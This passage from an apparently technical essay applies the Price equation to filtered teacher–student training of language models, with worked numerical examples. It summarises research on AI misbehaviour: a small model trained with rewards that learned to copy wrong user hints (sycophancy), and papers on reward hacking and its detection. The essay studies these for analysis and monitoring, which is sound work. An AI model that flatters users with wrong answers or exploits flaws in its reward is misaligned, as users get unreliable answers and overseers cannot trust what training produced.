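where the last average is over the later items. Borgstede applies this to cultural influence, much as cultural fitness divides the credit for a learner's style, and also to learning by reinforcement. In the second case, the earlier items are one individual's past actions, and the weight of each action is proportional to the reinforcement it received. A filter is similar, with a reinforcement of 1 for each kept answer and 0 for each discarded one.

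We can therefore treat all 3,500 kept answers as equal joint parents of everything the student writes. Fitness is 0 for a discarded answer and 1/0.35 = 2.86 for a kept one. The predicted score of every student answer is the kept mean, 0.571. A cautious student answer exceeds this prediction by 0.429, and any other answer falls short by 0.571. Since 52% of the student's answers are cautious, the average difference is −0.051. The covariance is +0.171, so the result is the same as before.

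This shows that the equation does not require individual parents, but it leaves open whether equal weights are right. A student's answer about medicines is presumably influenced more by kept answers about medicines than by kept answers about cooking. Borgstede derives the weights from a theory of how influence works in each case and concedes that influence between people is often difficult to measure. Equal weights also give every student answer the same prediction, so the calculation provides no more information than subtracting the averages.

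The student also has ancestors outside the kept set, in whatever it learned before. In Le's experiments with OPT-125m, when each generation restarted from the original pretrained model and learned only from the previous generation's text, the training text retained 0.59 of its rare-word coverage after ten generations, although drift alone predicted 0.33. Le thinks the pretrained model was resupplying rare words. A further test on research abstracts written after OPT's pretraining supports this explanation, because models that carried their parameters forward between generations became worse at predicting rare words than models that restarted. If we treat only the kept answers as parents, the training shift includes influences of this kind, and they could account for part of the −0.051 in the example.

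### The ideal student

Riis's third theorem gives a baseline for how large we should expect the training shift to be. Developers usually train a student to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is high when the student gave a low probability to the token that came next. The expected penalty is the text's unpredictability, which the student cannot affect, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's next-token probabilities and the student's. This divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so a student that can represent the filtered text's probabilities and reaches the minimum recovers them. A student that can't represent them learns the closest approximation it can, as measured by KL divergence.

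The filter accepts or rejects whole answers, while the student learns one token at a time. Riis links the two through the acceptance value of a token, the chance that an answer will pass if it continues with that token. In the filtered text, a token's probability is its original probability multiplied by its acceptance value and divided by the average acceptance value at that point. For instance, if the first word of an answer determined whether it was cautious, a cautious opening would have an acceptance value of 0.50 and any other opening 0.25, with an average of 0.35. The probability of a cautious opening would rise from 0.40 to 0.571. A student that had learned these probabilities would write like the filtered teacher without needing a filter. Its training shift would be zero, and the entire change from teacher to student would be the selection differential.

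Riis reports that a smoothed three-word model and a small neural network both moved toward the same target when trained on the same filtered text, but does not claim that large language models behave like n-gram models. With finite data, the student learns the frequencies in the particular answers that passed, including any drift. The theorem also requires the student to answer by sampling from its probabilities. A student with a 57% chance of being cautious on every prompt would be cautious every time if it always gave its most likely kind of answer, and the training shift would be +0.429 despite perfect learning.

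A less obvious condition is that the filter must not change the mix of prompts. The theorem concerns the probability of each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens, whereas the kept mean averages over all kept answers. Suppose that 5,000 of the teacher's 10,000 answers were to medical prompts, and that 3,000 of these were cautious, compared with 1,000 of the other 5,000. With the same keep probabilities as before, the filter keeps 2,000 medical answers, 75% of them cautious, and 1,500 others, 33% of them cautious. The kept mean is still 0.571, but medical prompts now account for 57% of the training set instead of half.

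A perfect student would be cautious on 75% of medical prompts and 33% of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 0.542, a training shift of −0.030. The mix of prompts, rather than a failure of learning, could therefore account for more than half of the −0.051 in the example. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same number of answers to every prompt.

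## Filtering as transmission bias between teacher and student

Output-level accounting treats the teacher's answers as the population, but answers have no values and don't produce further answers. The habit of warning users 40% of the time belongs to the teacher, and the developer wants to know how that habit changes in the student. If we therefore treat models as the population, the filter's contribution moves from the selection term to the transmission term.

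### The argument from one lineage

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) follows the biologist Richard Lewontin in setting three requirements for selection: members of a population vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some members propagate more than others. A teacher with a single student is a population of one, so the covariance of fitness and trait is zero. In the running example, the student scored 0.52, and the whole change of +0.12 is due to transmission.

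Several lineages can run side by side without selection between them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) defines a lineage as a chain of models in which each produces the training data for the next. The first teacher is a copy of a base model with an added preference for owls. It continues sequences of numbers, and a filter keeps only continuations made of digits and punctuation. Three lineages are meant to transmit the preference, and every model in a chain has one successor. Fitness is therefore equal throughout, and any trend comes from transmission, as in the transmission chains that psychologists use to study stories.

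Counting models also makes parentage easier to assign, because the student as a whole descends from the teacher as a whole. But the student may have a second ancestor. In *Marathoner*, Qwen3.5-9B learned from Kimi K3's work but started with weights from its own earlier training, so we could call it a child of Kimi K3, a modified Qwen, or both. The single-lineage argument is clearest when the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

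The selection term is exactly zero because there is only one teacher. It would be zero whether the filter kept only cautious answers, kept answers at random, or didn't exist, so we can't infer anything about the filter from it. The argument for treating filtering as transmission bias rests on the claim that models are the right population, which the Price equation cannot settle.

### Meiotic drive

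Biologists face the same choice of level with genes. An animal that carries two versions of a gene normally passes each to half of its offspring. In meiotic drive, one version gets into more than half, sometimes by disabling sperm that lack it.

Suppose every male in a population has one copy of a driving gene and one ordinary copy, and the driver disables half of the sperm without it. Out of 100 sperm, all 50 with the driver remain functional, along with 25 of the others. The driver's share of functional sperm rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

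If the population is gene copies, fitness is the chance of surviving, which is 1 for the driver and 0.5 for the ordinary gene. Mean fitness is 0.75 and the covariance is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125, so selection contributes 0.125/0.75 = +0.167. If the population is males who all father equal numbers of offspring, fitness doesn't vary. Each male's surviving sperm carry the driver more often than his own cells do, so the same +0.167 counts as transmission.

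Selection among gene copies inside an individual changes the sample that its descendants receive, so it is a transmission bias when the population is made up of individuals (Frank 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*). In yeast, for example, shortened mitochondrial genomes can copy themselves faster than complete ones and spread within a cell, even though they reduce the cell's fitness.

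In filtered training, the teacher corresponds to the male and its answers to the sperm. The developer's filter removes some of the answers, as the driver removes some of the sperm. The transmission term includes every cause of a difference between parent and offspring, so the accounting is the same even though the filter is outside the teacher and the driver is part of the animal.

Frank separates biased changes in transmission from unbiased ones, such as mutations that are equally likely to raise or lower a trait. Unbiased changes make offspring resemble their parents less without shifting the average. A filter that favours caution is a biased change, unlike one that selects outputs at random.

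The rule also applies above the level of individuals. Frank describes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's analysis of mammals, in which genera of small animals produce new genera faster, while body size tends to increase within genera. If genera are the population, the trend within them counts as transmission, even where it results from selection among species or individual animals.

### The nested equation

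One objection to calling the filter transmission is that the transmission term doesn't show what the filter did. The term would be the same whether the student's +0.12 came from a strong filter and some loss in training, or from no filter and a student that became more cautious for unrelated reasons.

In work published in 1972, Price applied his equation a second time, expanding the change within each member of a population into its own Price equation. Frank writes out this expansion in his article on the Price equation and traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to it.

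Let Zᵢ be the average trait score of teacher i and Wᵢ its fitness, here the number of kept answers it supplies for each answer it writes. Suppose that every teacher writes the same number of answers. The equation for models is

ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z)/W̄ + E(WΔZ)/W̄

For each teacher, ΔZᵢ is the student's average score minus the teacher's. We can go from one to the other by way of the kept mean:

ΔZᵢ = (kept meanᵢ − Zᵢ) + (student's score − kept meanᵢ)

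The first bracket is the teacher's selection differential and the second is the training shift, tᵢ. By the covariance formula for a filter,

ΔZᵢ = Covᵢ(a, z)/āᵢ + tᵢ

Substituting this into the equation for models gives

ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z)/W̄ + E[W × Covᵢ(a, z)/āᵢ]/W̄ + E(Wt)/W̄

The three terms are selection between teachers, filtering within teachers, and training. In the standard equation, filtering and training together make up transmission.

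With one teacher, the between-teacher term is zero and the equation reduces to +0.171 − 0.051, the same two numbers as in output-level accounting. By selecting among answers, the filter biases what passes from teacher to student.

There is some basis for choosing one level over another. Following the biologist George Williams, Frank treats an evolutionary unit as hereditary information on which selection acts several times more strongly than imperfect transmission. Answers come closer to this standard than models do, since the filter's +0.171 is over three times the size of the training shift, whereas a lone teacher undergoes no selection. However, an answer is hereditary only in the sense that a student learns from it.

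### Two teachers

Now suppose the 10,000 answers come from two teachers, each of which writes 5,000. Of these, 60% of teacher A's answers and 20% of teacher B's are cautious, so 40% of all the answers are still cautious. The filter still keeps half of the cautious answers and a quarter of the others.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers written | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
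| Other answers written | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Cautious answers kept | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Other answers kept | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean before filtering | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Kept mean | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
| Selection differential | +0.150 | +0.133 | +0.171 |

The pool's shift of +0.171 is larger than the shift within either teacher, because teacher A also supplies more of the kept answers than teacher B.

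To find the between-teacher part, we use the two acceptance rates as fitness:

- E(WZ) = (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20)/2 = 0.15
- W̄Z̄ = 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14
- Cov(W, Z) = 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01
- Selection between teachers = 0.01/0.35 = +0.029

The within-teacher part starts with the covariance among each teacher's own answers:

- Teacher A: 0.60 × 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.06, and 0.06/0.40 = +0.150
- Teacher B: 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.04, and 0.04/0.30 = +0.133
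- Average weighted by fitness: (0.40 × 0.150 + 0.30 × 0.133)/2 = 0.05
- Filtering within teachers = 0.05/0.35 = +0.143

To four decimal places, the two parts are 0.0286 and 0.1429, and their total is 0.1714. Selection between the teachers accounts for exactly one sixth of the total.

That fraction is the share of the variance in caution that lies between teachers. A cautious answer is 25 percentage points more likely to pass than one that isn't cautious, whichever teacher wrote it, so every covariance here is 0.25 times the corresponding variance. The variance of caution across the pool is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The variance between the two teachers' averages is 0.04, one sixth of the total, and the remaining 0.20 is within teachers. Frank uses the same ratio of between-group to total variance as the weight of selection between groups.

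If both teachers were cautious 40% of the time, the between-teacher part would be zero, as it is with a single teacher. If one were cautious 80% of the time and the other never, it would be two thirds of the total. If each of the 10,000 answers came from its own teacher that always answered the same way, all the variance would lie between teachers, and the whole +0.171 would be selection among models.

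Suppose the developer trains one student on all 3,500 kept answers and the student again scores 0.52. Teacher A supplied 57% of the training set and teacher B 43%, so we can treat each as a partial parent of the student, weighted by its share. The change of +0.12 is then the sum of +0.029 from selection between teachers, +0.143 from filtering within them and −0.051 from training, apart from rounding.

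The student scores 0.230 below teacher A's kept mean and 0.187 above teacher B's. These training shifts are large mostly because the same student is compared with both teachers, and they don't show that it learned badly from either. Their average, weighted by the teachers' shares, is −0.051.

### When the between-teacher term is a by-product

The +0.029 may not be evidence that the filter favours teacher A, for a reason Okasha and Otsuka give in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. If fast deer survive better than slow deer, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow ones, even though belonging to the herd does nothing for any particular deer. The covariance between herds is positive, but it is a side effect of selection among individuals. Okasha and Otsuka credit the distinction to Williams, who called such a benefit "fortuitous" and did not count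 it as a group adaptation.

Our filter likewise ignores who wrote an answer, so a cautious answer has a 50% chance of passing whether it comes from A or B. Teacher A does better only because it writes more answers of the kind the filter keeps. A developer who refused all answers from any teacher with a poor safety record would be judging teachers rather than individual answers, but we could not tell from the equation alone which kind of filter produced a given covariance.

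### Equal numbers from each teacher

The developer could use the same number of kept answers from each teacher. The training set would then contain all 1,500 of teacher B's kept answers and a random 1,500 of teacher A's 2,000. On average, 1,125 of the answers drawn from teacher A would be cautious. Adding teacher B's 500 cautious answers makes 1,625 out of 3,000, a kept mean of 0.542.

Both teachers now have a fitness of 1,500/5,000 = 0.30, so the covariance between fitness and caution is zero. Filtering within the teachers contributes (0.150 + 0.133)/2 = +0.142, which is the entire shift from 0.40. This contribution was +0.143 in the open pool because teacher A, whose answers the filter shifts more, had more weight there.

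Introducing the quota lowers the total by 0.030, slightly more than the equation's +0.029 term for selection between teachers. The difference is an interaction between selection and transmission bias. Okasha and Otsuka show that the effects of the two add up to the total only when a parent's fitness is uncorrelated with its transmission bias. Here the fitter teacher also has the larger bias. Meiotic drive often creates the opposite correlation, since animals that carry a driver tend to be less viable.

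Biologists distinguish hard selection, in which groups with fitter members contribute more to the next generation, from soft selection, in which each group contributes a fixed number. The open pool corresponds to hard selection and the quota to soft selection. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used the covariance approach to split both into within-group and between-group parts. In nature, limited space can act as a quota. Frank notes that when limited space holds all groups to about the same output, little selection occurs between them and the within-group part dominates.

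Under the quota, only 1,500 of teacher A's surviving answers can enter the training set, so each has a three-in-four chance of inclusion. A cautious answer from teacher A therefore has a 37.5% chance overall, compared with 50% for one from teacher B. The quota makes an answer's chances depend on which teacher wrote it, which they did not in the open pool, even though it reduces the between-teacher covariance from a positive value to zero.

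According to Bourrat (2016), Okasha had earlier argued that rival statistical methods generally identify causes better than the nested Price equation, but that the Price approach works better for soft selection. Bourrat replies that neither the Price equation nor its rivals give an adequate causal account of soft selection, and that the Price equation generally cannot detect by-products that cross levels. The two-teacher numbers support the second point, because we can identify the +0.029 as a by-product only by knowing how the filter works.

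The groups don't have to be models either. Frank stresses that the algebra works for any grouping, including ones with no biological meaning. The medical and other prompts in the previous section had the same cautious shares as the two teachers, so the +0.171 would split in the same way between and within kinds of prompt. Only a grouping by model is relevant to whether models compete.

### Competition for a place in the pool

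Several authors expect competition among AI systems to shape the systems' values. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes the concern that selection among them could favour traits harmful to people. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark results as the source of selection pressure, because they influence which models are funded and deployed.

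One developer's filtering of one lineage is not competition of this sort, since the student in the running example became more cautious without any model outcompeting another. If a company's models grow more cautious from one version to the next, the trend alone is not evidence that cautious models do better in the market, because the company's filter could have produced all of it.

A single developer can still select among models in other ways. Suppose it trains three students on the same kept answers, and they score 0.49, 0.52 and 0.55 because of random differences in training. If the developer releases only the most cautious student, which scores 0.55, selection among models adds 0.03 to the students' average of 0.52. The filter's contribution is still part of the transmission from teacher to student.

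Part of the effect of filtering a shared pool comes from competition between teachers. In the open pool, teacher A wrote half of the answers but 57% of those that passed, so teacher B's share fell. Public text can work like such a pool when several companies' models write it and later models learn from it. Riis points out that a later model inherits the effect of any filtering the text has gone through. It also inherits the balance between the models that wrote the text. How much competition matters depends on how much those models differ. In the example, competition accounted for a sixth of the change.

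Competition can also push a trait in the opposite direction from the filter. Suppose the filter also tests code, and teacher B is the better programmer. The filter keeps 30% of teacher A's cautious answers and 15% of its others, but 60% and 30% of teacher B's. Within each teacher's output, a cautious answer is still twice as likely to pass as any other. Teacher A now supplies 900 cautious answers and 300 others, and teacher B supplies 600 and 1,200.

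The pool's kept mean is 1,500/3,000 = 0.50, up 0.10 from 0.40. The acceptance rates are 0.24 and 0.36, so selection between teachers contributes [(0.24 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.20)/2 − 0.30 × 0.40]/0.30 = −0.04. Filtering within teachers contributes +0.14. A developer who looked only at the total might conclude that cautious models were gaining share in the pool, when their share was falling. Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton used the nested equation to study altruism, where the two effects have the opposite signs because altruists lose out within their group but groups with more altruists do better.

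### An experiment with competing agents

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated markets in which AI agents really do compete. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents, with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts, replaced those that ran out of money. No agent received the payment rule or any feedback.

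Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for each output token but did not penalise mistakes. In eight of the second market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

These agents had different numbers of successors, so the covariance between models can be nonzero. But rewriting the prompts could also change accuracy, which would be transmission. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones, so the expected selection term is zero.

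Accuracy in the neutral version rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out some bias in the rewriting. If the bias was real, it may have contributed to the rise in the market that fined mistakes. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the apparent bias. Showing that competition has changed the values of commercial models would require a similar comparison to rule out transmission effects, including a company's filtering.

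### Price's equation for model lineages

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) sets out when evolutionary theory applies to whole models. The trait is a model's encoding, which determines which differences between states of the world show up in its predictions. Fitness is performance across many tasks, and reproduction includes fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and building the next generation.

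Dalla Riva proves that a set of model lineages is a Darwinian population if new models inherit much of their structure from older ones, lineages differ in their encodings, success in use makes a lineage more likely to be copied or developed further, and this success depends on the performance of the whole model.

Dalla Riva needs stricter assumptions to apply the full theory. A model's fitness must depend on its own performance and not on which rivals exist, developers must choose parents in proportion to fitness, and offspring must inherit the parent's encoding apart from mutations that follow a fixed rule. The population then follows the Wright–Fisher model with selection, and results based on the Price equation hold on average. Selection pushes lineages toward encodings that keep the distinctions their tasks require.

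Dalla Riva denies that this result carries over to a single training run. Gradient descent within one run is, in Dalla Riva's terms, "developmental optimisation", comparable to the growth of one organism and part of the process that turns a parent lineage into its offspring. Dalla Riva also lists changes to the training data mix as mutations. On this view, a filter that selects one student's training data is part of transmission, though consistently selecting for caution makes it a biased mutation.

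Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation for single training runs and use it to track traits closely. Despite appearances, this does not contradict the point above, because their population consists of outputs and the equation is an identity that holds at both levels. Dalla Riva's theory of how competing lineages evolve does not carry over to a single run, which contains no competing lineages.

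Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small language models. In one experiment, the inherited trait was the fraction of a model's training code that still contained its brackets. The models learned only to predict the next token. Those that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets were more likely to become parents. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

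Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in such controlled populations than in commercial markets, where a model's success may depend heavily on its rivals, the tasks that matter may change quickly, and engineers may alter the objective.

A filter is a rule about training data, as was the inherited trait in the bracket experiment. Suppose one company's filter favours caution, its models attract more customers, and other companies build on those models and adopt the filter. The filter would then spread through selection between lineages, while its effect on each new student would still be part of transmission.

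## How the definition of fitness moves the credit, and what a causal test would show

In both accountings so far, fitness depends on the filter. Realised-change accounting instead defines fitness by the end result. The population consists of outputs, and an output's fitness is the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. An answer that the teacher would write once in 1,000 attempts and the student twice has a fitness of 2, whether or not it ever passed through the filter.

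### Fitness measured after training

Soubki and colleagues derive this version of the equation. Let p(y) be the teacher's probability of output y, p′(y) the student's, and ω(y) = p′(y)/p(y) the fitness. The average of ω over the teacher's outputs is the sum of p(y) × p′(y)/p(y). That is the sum of the student's probabilities, which is 1, so we don't need to divide by mean fitness. The student's average trait score is E[ω(z + Δz)], where Δz is any change in the score of the same output between the two models. Subtracting the teacher's average, z̄, leaves

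Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ωΔz)

Δz is zero for a trait that we can score from the text alone. An answer that warns the user of a risk contains the same warning whichever model writes it, so its score stays at 1. The transmission term is therefore zero, and the covariance term equals the whole change in the average.

In the running example, cautious answers make up 40% of the teacher's output and 52% of the student's, so their average fitness is 0.52/0.40 = 1.3. For the other answers it is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. E(ωz) is 0.40 × 1.3 = 0.52, and subtracting the teacher's 0.40 leaves a covariance of +0.12. Dividing the keep probabilities by the acceptance rate, so that they also average 1, gives 1.43 for cautious answers and 0.71 for the others. The realised fitness values of 1.3 and 0.8 are closer to 1 because training passed on only part of the filter's effect.

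Frank's article on algorithmic learning distinguishes these two quantities. Fitness always describes how frequencies actually changed, while a performance function describes forces that change them. The two match only when the performance function includes all the forces at work. Here the keep probability serves as the performance function, and the difference between 1.43 and 1.3 comes from whatever else happens during training.

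Realised-change accounting loses its transmission term because it matches the generations by type instead of by descent. Mann stresses that in the standard equation, the later values for a type are those of its descendants, not those of whichever individuals are of that type later. Suppose half of a population is 160 cm tall, half is 170 cm, and everyone has one child. A fifth of the shorter parents' children grow to 170 cm, and all other children match their parents' height. The mean rises from 165 to 166 cm. Under the standard equation, all parents are equally fit, so the whole 1 cm increase counts as transmission. If we match people by height instead, the 170 cm type has grown from 50% to 60% of the population. Its fitness is 1.2, the fitness of the 160 cm type is 0.8, and the whole increase counts as selection.

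The student's output y likewise "descends" from the teacher's output y only because the two texts are identical. Lewens objected to defining descent by resemblance in the case of the gadget builders, and the objection applies here too, since the transmission term for caution would be zero whatever the result of training. But the mathematics allows such a link, because the relation between earlier and later items in Borgstede's generalised equation can express any kind of connection. Matching by text also means the developer doesn't have to work out which kept answers influenced a particular student answer, which is difficult.

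### Hitchhiking traits

Soubki and colleagues developed their version for reinforcement learning rather than output filtering. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, then raises the probability of answers that earned more than the group's average reward and lowers that of answers that earned less. A poor answer therefore changes the model, whereas an answer that a filter discards has no effect on the student. The derivation doesn't depend on how the probabilities changed, so it covers both cases, but the experiments tested only reinforcement learning.

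They study what they call hitchhiker traits, which the reward does not target but which become more or less common as training shifts probability between answers. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on a hidden quality score. The trait spread when high-quality answers were more likely to have it and declined when they were less likely to have it, although the rewards were the same in both cases.

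In their first experiment on a language model, the trait was sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, which was a user's suggested answer. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with less reliable hints or none. Each question had four options, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward on average than guessing.

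For each update, Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from the model as it was before the update and calculated how likely the updated model was to write the same answers. They used this to calculate ω for each answer, and then the covariance. They summed the covariances over all updates and compared the total with the change they measured in fresh answers. On a scale where 0 means that the hint has no effect and 1 means that the model always copies it, the average estimate for each condition was within 0.033 of the measured change.

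The second experiment tracked internal traits in Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learned to solve word problems. The traits were 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate, measurable features. After training, the same text may activate a feature more or less strongly, which would make the transmission term nonzero. Soubki and colleagues prevented this by training only the layers after the one they measured. For the ten features that initially correlated with reward, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 means they match in size.

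When each output has a fixed trait score, E(ωz) is the new average by definition, so with unlimited samples the estimate and the measurement would be identical. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that selection drives the traits. The experiments do show that 512 to 1,024 sampled answers per update can be enough to estimate the covariance in small models.

When Soubki and colleagues repeated the second experiment and trained every layer, some transmission terms were large. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features that had started with a positive correlation with reward, but only 2% as large for the five that had started with a negative correlation. For one feature, selection contributed about +0.10 over the first three updates and transmission about −0.15, so the feature's average level fell even though training favoured answers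 that activated it.

The repeat also showed that a few answers can dominate the covariance. An answer's fitness is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small changes compound. If training raises the probability of every token in a 500-token answer by 1%, the answer's fitness is about 145. Over those three updates, the 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. A student in filtered training is usually many more updates away from its teacher, so a developer would probably have to save intermediate models and add up the changes between them.

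### Reweighting old outputs and producing new ones

The derivation assumes that the teacher could have produced everything the student produces. If p(y) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the output has no parent. *PRICE-RL* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for designing biological sequences, uses this boundary to separate selection from transmission. Selection reweights sequences the model already covers, and transmission moves the model into new regions of sequence space.

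Suppose 5% of the student's answers in the running example were cautious ones of a kind the teacher never wrote. Of the other 95 percentage points, 47 would be cautious answers, a share of 49.5%. Reweighting the teacher's outputs would then account for the rise from 0.40 to 0.495, and new outputs would account for the remaining 0.025. A filter contributes only to the reweighting because it cannot add outputs, but the training that follows could contribute to both parts.

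This boundary is blurred for language models because a model that samples from all of its token probabilities has some chance of writing any text. The developer would therefore have to choose a probability below which an output counts as new. Soubki and colleagues would count both parts as selection wherever the teacher's probability is above zero.

*PRICE-RL* uses the relative size of the two terms to steer training and to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. In all 16 test runs with a deliberately poor reward, this ratio gave a warning earlier than an alarm based on reward variance, by an average of 18.6 rounds. So the split is useful for monitoring, but these results don't show that it credits a filter correctly.

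The selection term in realised-change accounting can also include changes that the filter didn't cause. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, proves that if training did nothing except reweight answers by reward, any two equally rewarded answers to the same prompt would stay in the same ratio. The same is true of answers with equal keep probabilities. The filter in the running example keeps half of all cautious answers, whatever else they contain. If a tenth of the teacher's cautious answers to some prompt recommend seeing a doctor, about a tenth of the kept ones will too. If the student recommends a doctor in a fifth of its cautious answers to that prompt, something else in training must have caused the increase, but realised-change accounting would still record it as selection.

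### One change, three accounts

The derivations of the output-level and model-level figures are in the two previous sections. With the realised-change figures added, the one-teacher example looks like this:

| Accounting | Population | Fitness | Selection term | Transmission term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The teacher's outputs | Keep probability | +0.171 | −0.051 | +0.12 |
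| Realised-change | Outputs | Student's probability divided by teacher's | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Model-level | Whole models | Contribution to the next generation | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

A developer reporting how much of the change was due to selection could correctly answer +0.171, +0.12 or 0. Every row adds up to the observed change, so the developer cannot use arithmetic to choose among them.

### Convention or cause

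One response is that there is no choice to make. *The Value of Price* derives the equation from a set of basic concepts and concludes that it describes evolutionary change without explaining it. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* derives a generalised form and concludes that there is "not just one Price equation".

In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) traces the split to the rule for the change in a product. If z = bx, then Δz = bΔx + x′Δb, where x′ is the new value of x. Economists use this rule to study pay gaps. Suppose group A averages 12 years of schooling and earns 3,000 dollars for each year, while group B averages 10 years and earns 2,000 dollars for each. Average pay is then 36,000 dollars in group A and 20,000 in group B. At group A's rate, the two-year difference in schooling accounts for 6,000 dollars of the 16,000-dollar gap, and the difference in rates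 accounts for the other 10,000. At group B's rate, the figures are 4,000 dollars for schooling and 12,000 for the difference in rates.

According to Frank, economists often care most about the difference in rates, because it may reflect discrimination. The biologist R. A. Fisher applied the same algebra to fitness but focused on the other part, the change in gene frequencies, and treated the rest as context. The algebra can be read causally only when an analyst decides what to hold fixed in a what-if comparison, and Frank thinks such a reading almost always has a subjective component.

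Okasha and Otsuka agree that the algebra has no causal meaning of its own, but they think it lacks a causal model, which is a claim about which variables affect which others and can be false. In their default model, a parent's trait affects both its fitness and its offspring's trait, while fitness affects neither the parent's trait nor the accuracy of copying. Under this model, we can work out what would have happened without selection by making all parents equally fit and keeping everything else the same, including the total number of offspring. Without a causal assumption like this, there is no definite answer to what would have happened.

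Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, replies that this what-if comparison is poorly justified, that Okasha and Otsuka ignore hidden common causes for simplicity, and that partial derivatives would give a better causal account. Our developer could use a derivative to estimate the effect of a small adjustment, such as how much more cautious the student would become if the filter kept 51% of cautious answers instead of 50%.

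Hidden common causes can mislead. Okasha and Otsuka describe a gene that raises fertility but also makes its carriers move to a high-radiation area, where fewer survive and mutations are more frequent. Fitness and copying errors are then linked, and the terms of the equation no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. Answer length could have a similar effect in filtered training if reviewers preferred short answers and students learned them more accurately.

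Biologists often can't rerun evolution with the selection removed, but a developer can rerun training without the filter. The developer chooses which comparison to make, but the result is an empirical finding.

### The random-subset control

For the control, the developer draws 3,500 answers at random from the teacher's 10,000 and trains a second student on them in the same way as the first. This implements Okasha and Otsuka's what-if comparison, because every answer has the same chance of inclusion and the training set stays the same size. Training on all 10,000 answers would remove the filter but also change the amount of data. The difference between the two students' scores is the filter's effect. Le's random filter was this kind of control for rare words.

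To see what the control might show, we need an assumption about training. Suppose that the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so that the base model's score is 0.40, and that training moves it 70% of the way to the mean of its training set:

student's score = 0.7 × kept mean + 0.3 × 0.40

The filtered student scores 0.7 × 0.571 + 0.12 = 0.52, as before. The random subset has an expected mean of 0.40, so the student trained on it scores 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.40. The filter therefore caused the full +0.12. The −0.051 is the 30% of the selection differential that training did not pass on. Without the filter, the expected differential and this loss would both be zero, so the loss is not a separate effect making the student less cautious.

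A different training rule could also produce 0.52. If training lowered caution by 0.051 regardless of the data, the filtered student would score 0.571 − 0.051 = 0.52, but the random-subset student would score 0.349. The filter would then have caused +0.171 and training −0.051, just as in output-level accounting. The output-level figures are the same under both rules, so the developer needs the control to tell which rule is closer to the truth.

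The effect measured with the control can also differ from the selection term in all three accountings. Suppose the student starts from a different base model, with a caution score of 0.20. By the 0.7 rule, the filtered student scores 0.46 and the random-subset student 0.34. The filter still raises caution by 0.12, although the filtered student is only 0.06 more cautious than the teacher. The selection term is +0.171 in output-level accounting, +0.06 in realised-change accounting and 0 in model-level accounting.

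One student of each kind may not be enough. If the scores of students trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.03, as they did for the three students in the previous section, the difference between two single students has a standard error of about 0.042. An observed difference of 0.12 would then be less than three standard errors. With five students of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.019.

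The developer should also decide whether a change in the mix of prompts counts as part of the filter's effect. In the earlier example, filtering raised the share of medical prompts from 50% to 57%. A random subset with 57% medical prompts would have a mean of 0.429, so +0.029 of the +0.171 came from the mix of prompts and the rest from the choice among answers to similar prompts.

Even a clear result would show only that the filter made the student more cautious, not that the filter responded to caution. Reviewers might like long answers, which tend to contain more warnings. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, which Okasha and Otsuka use, there was selection *of* cautious answers but perhaps not selection *for* caution. Testing for the second requires changing the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues describe how Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds and glued extra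 feathers to others, and found that the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. A developer could add warnings to answers that lack them and check whether the filter keeps more of those answers than before.

### The discarded answers

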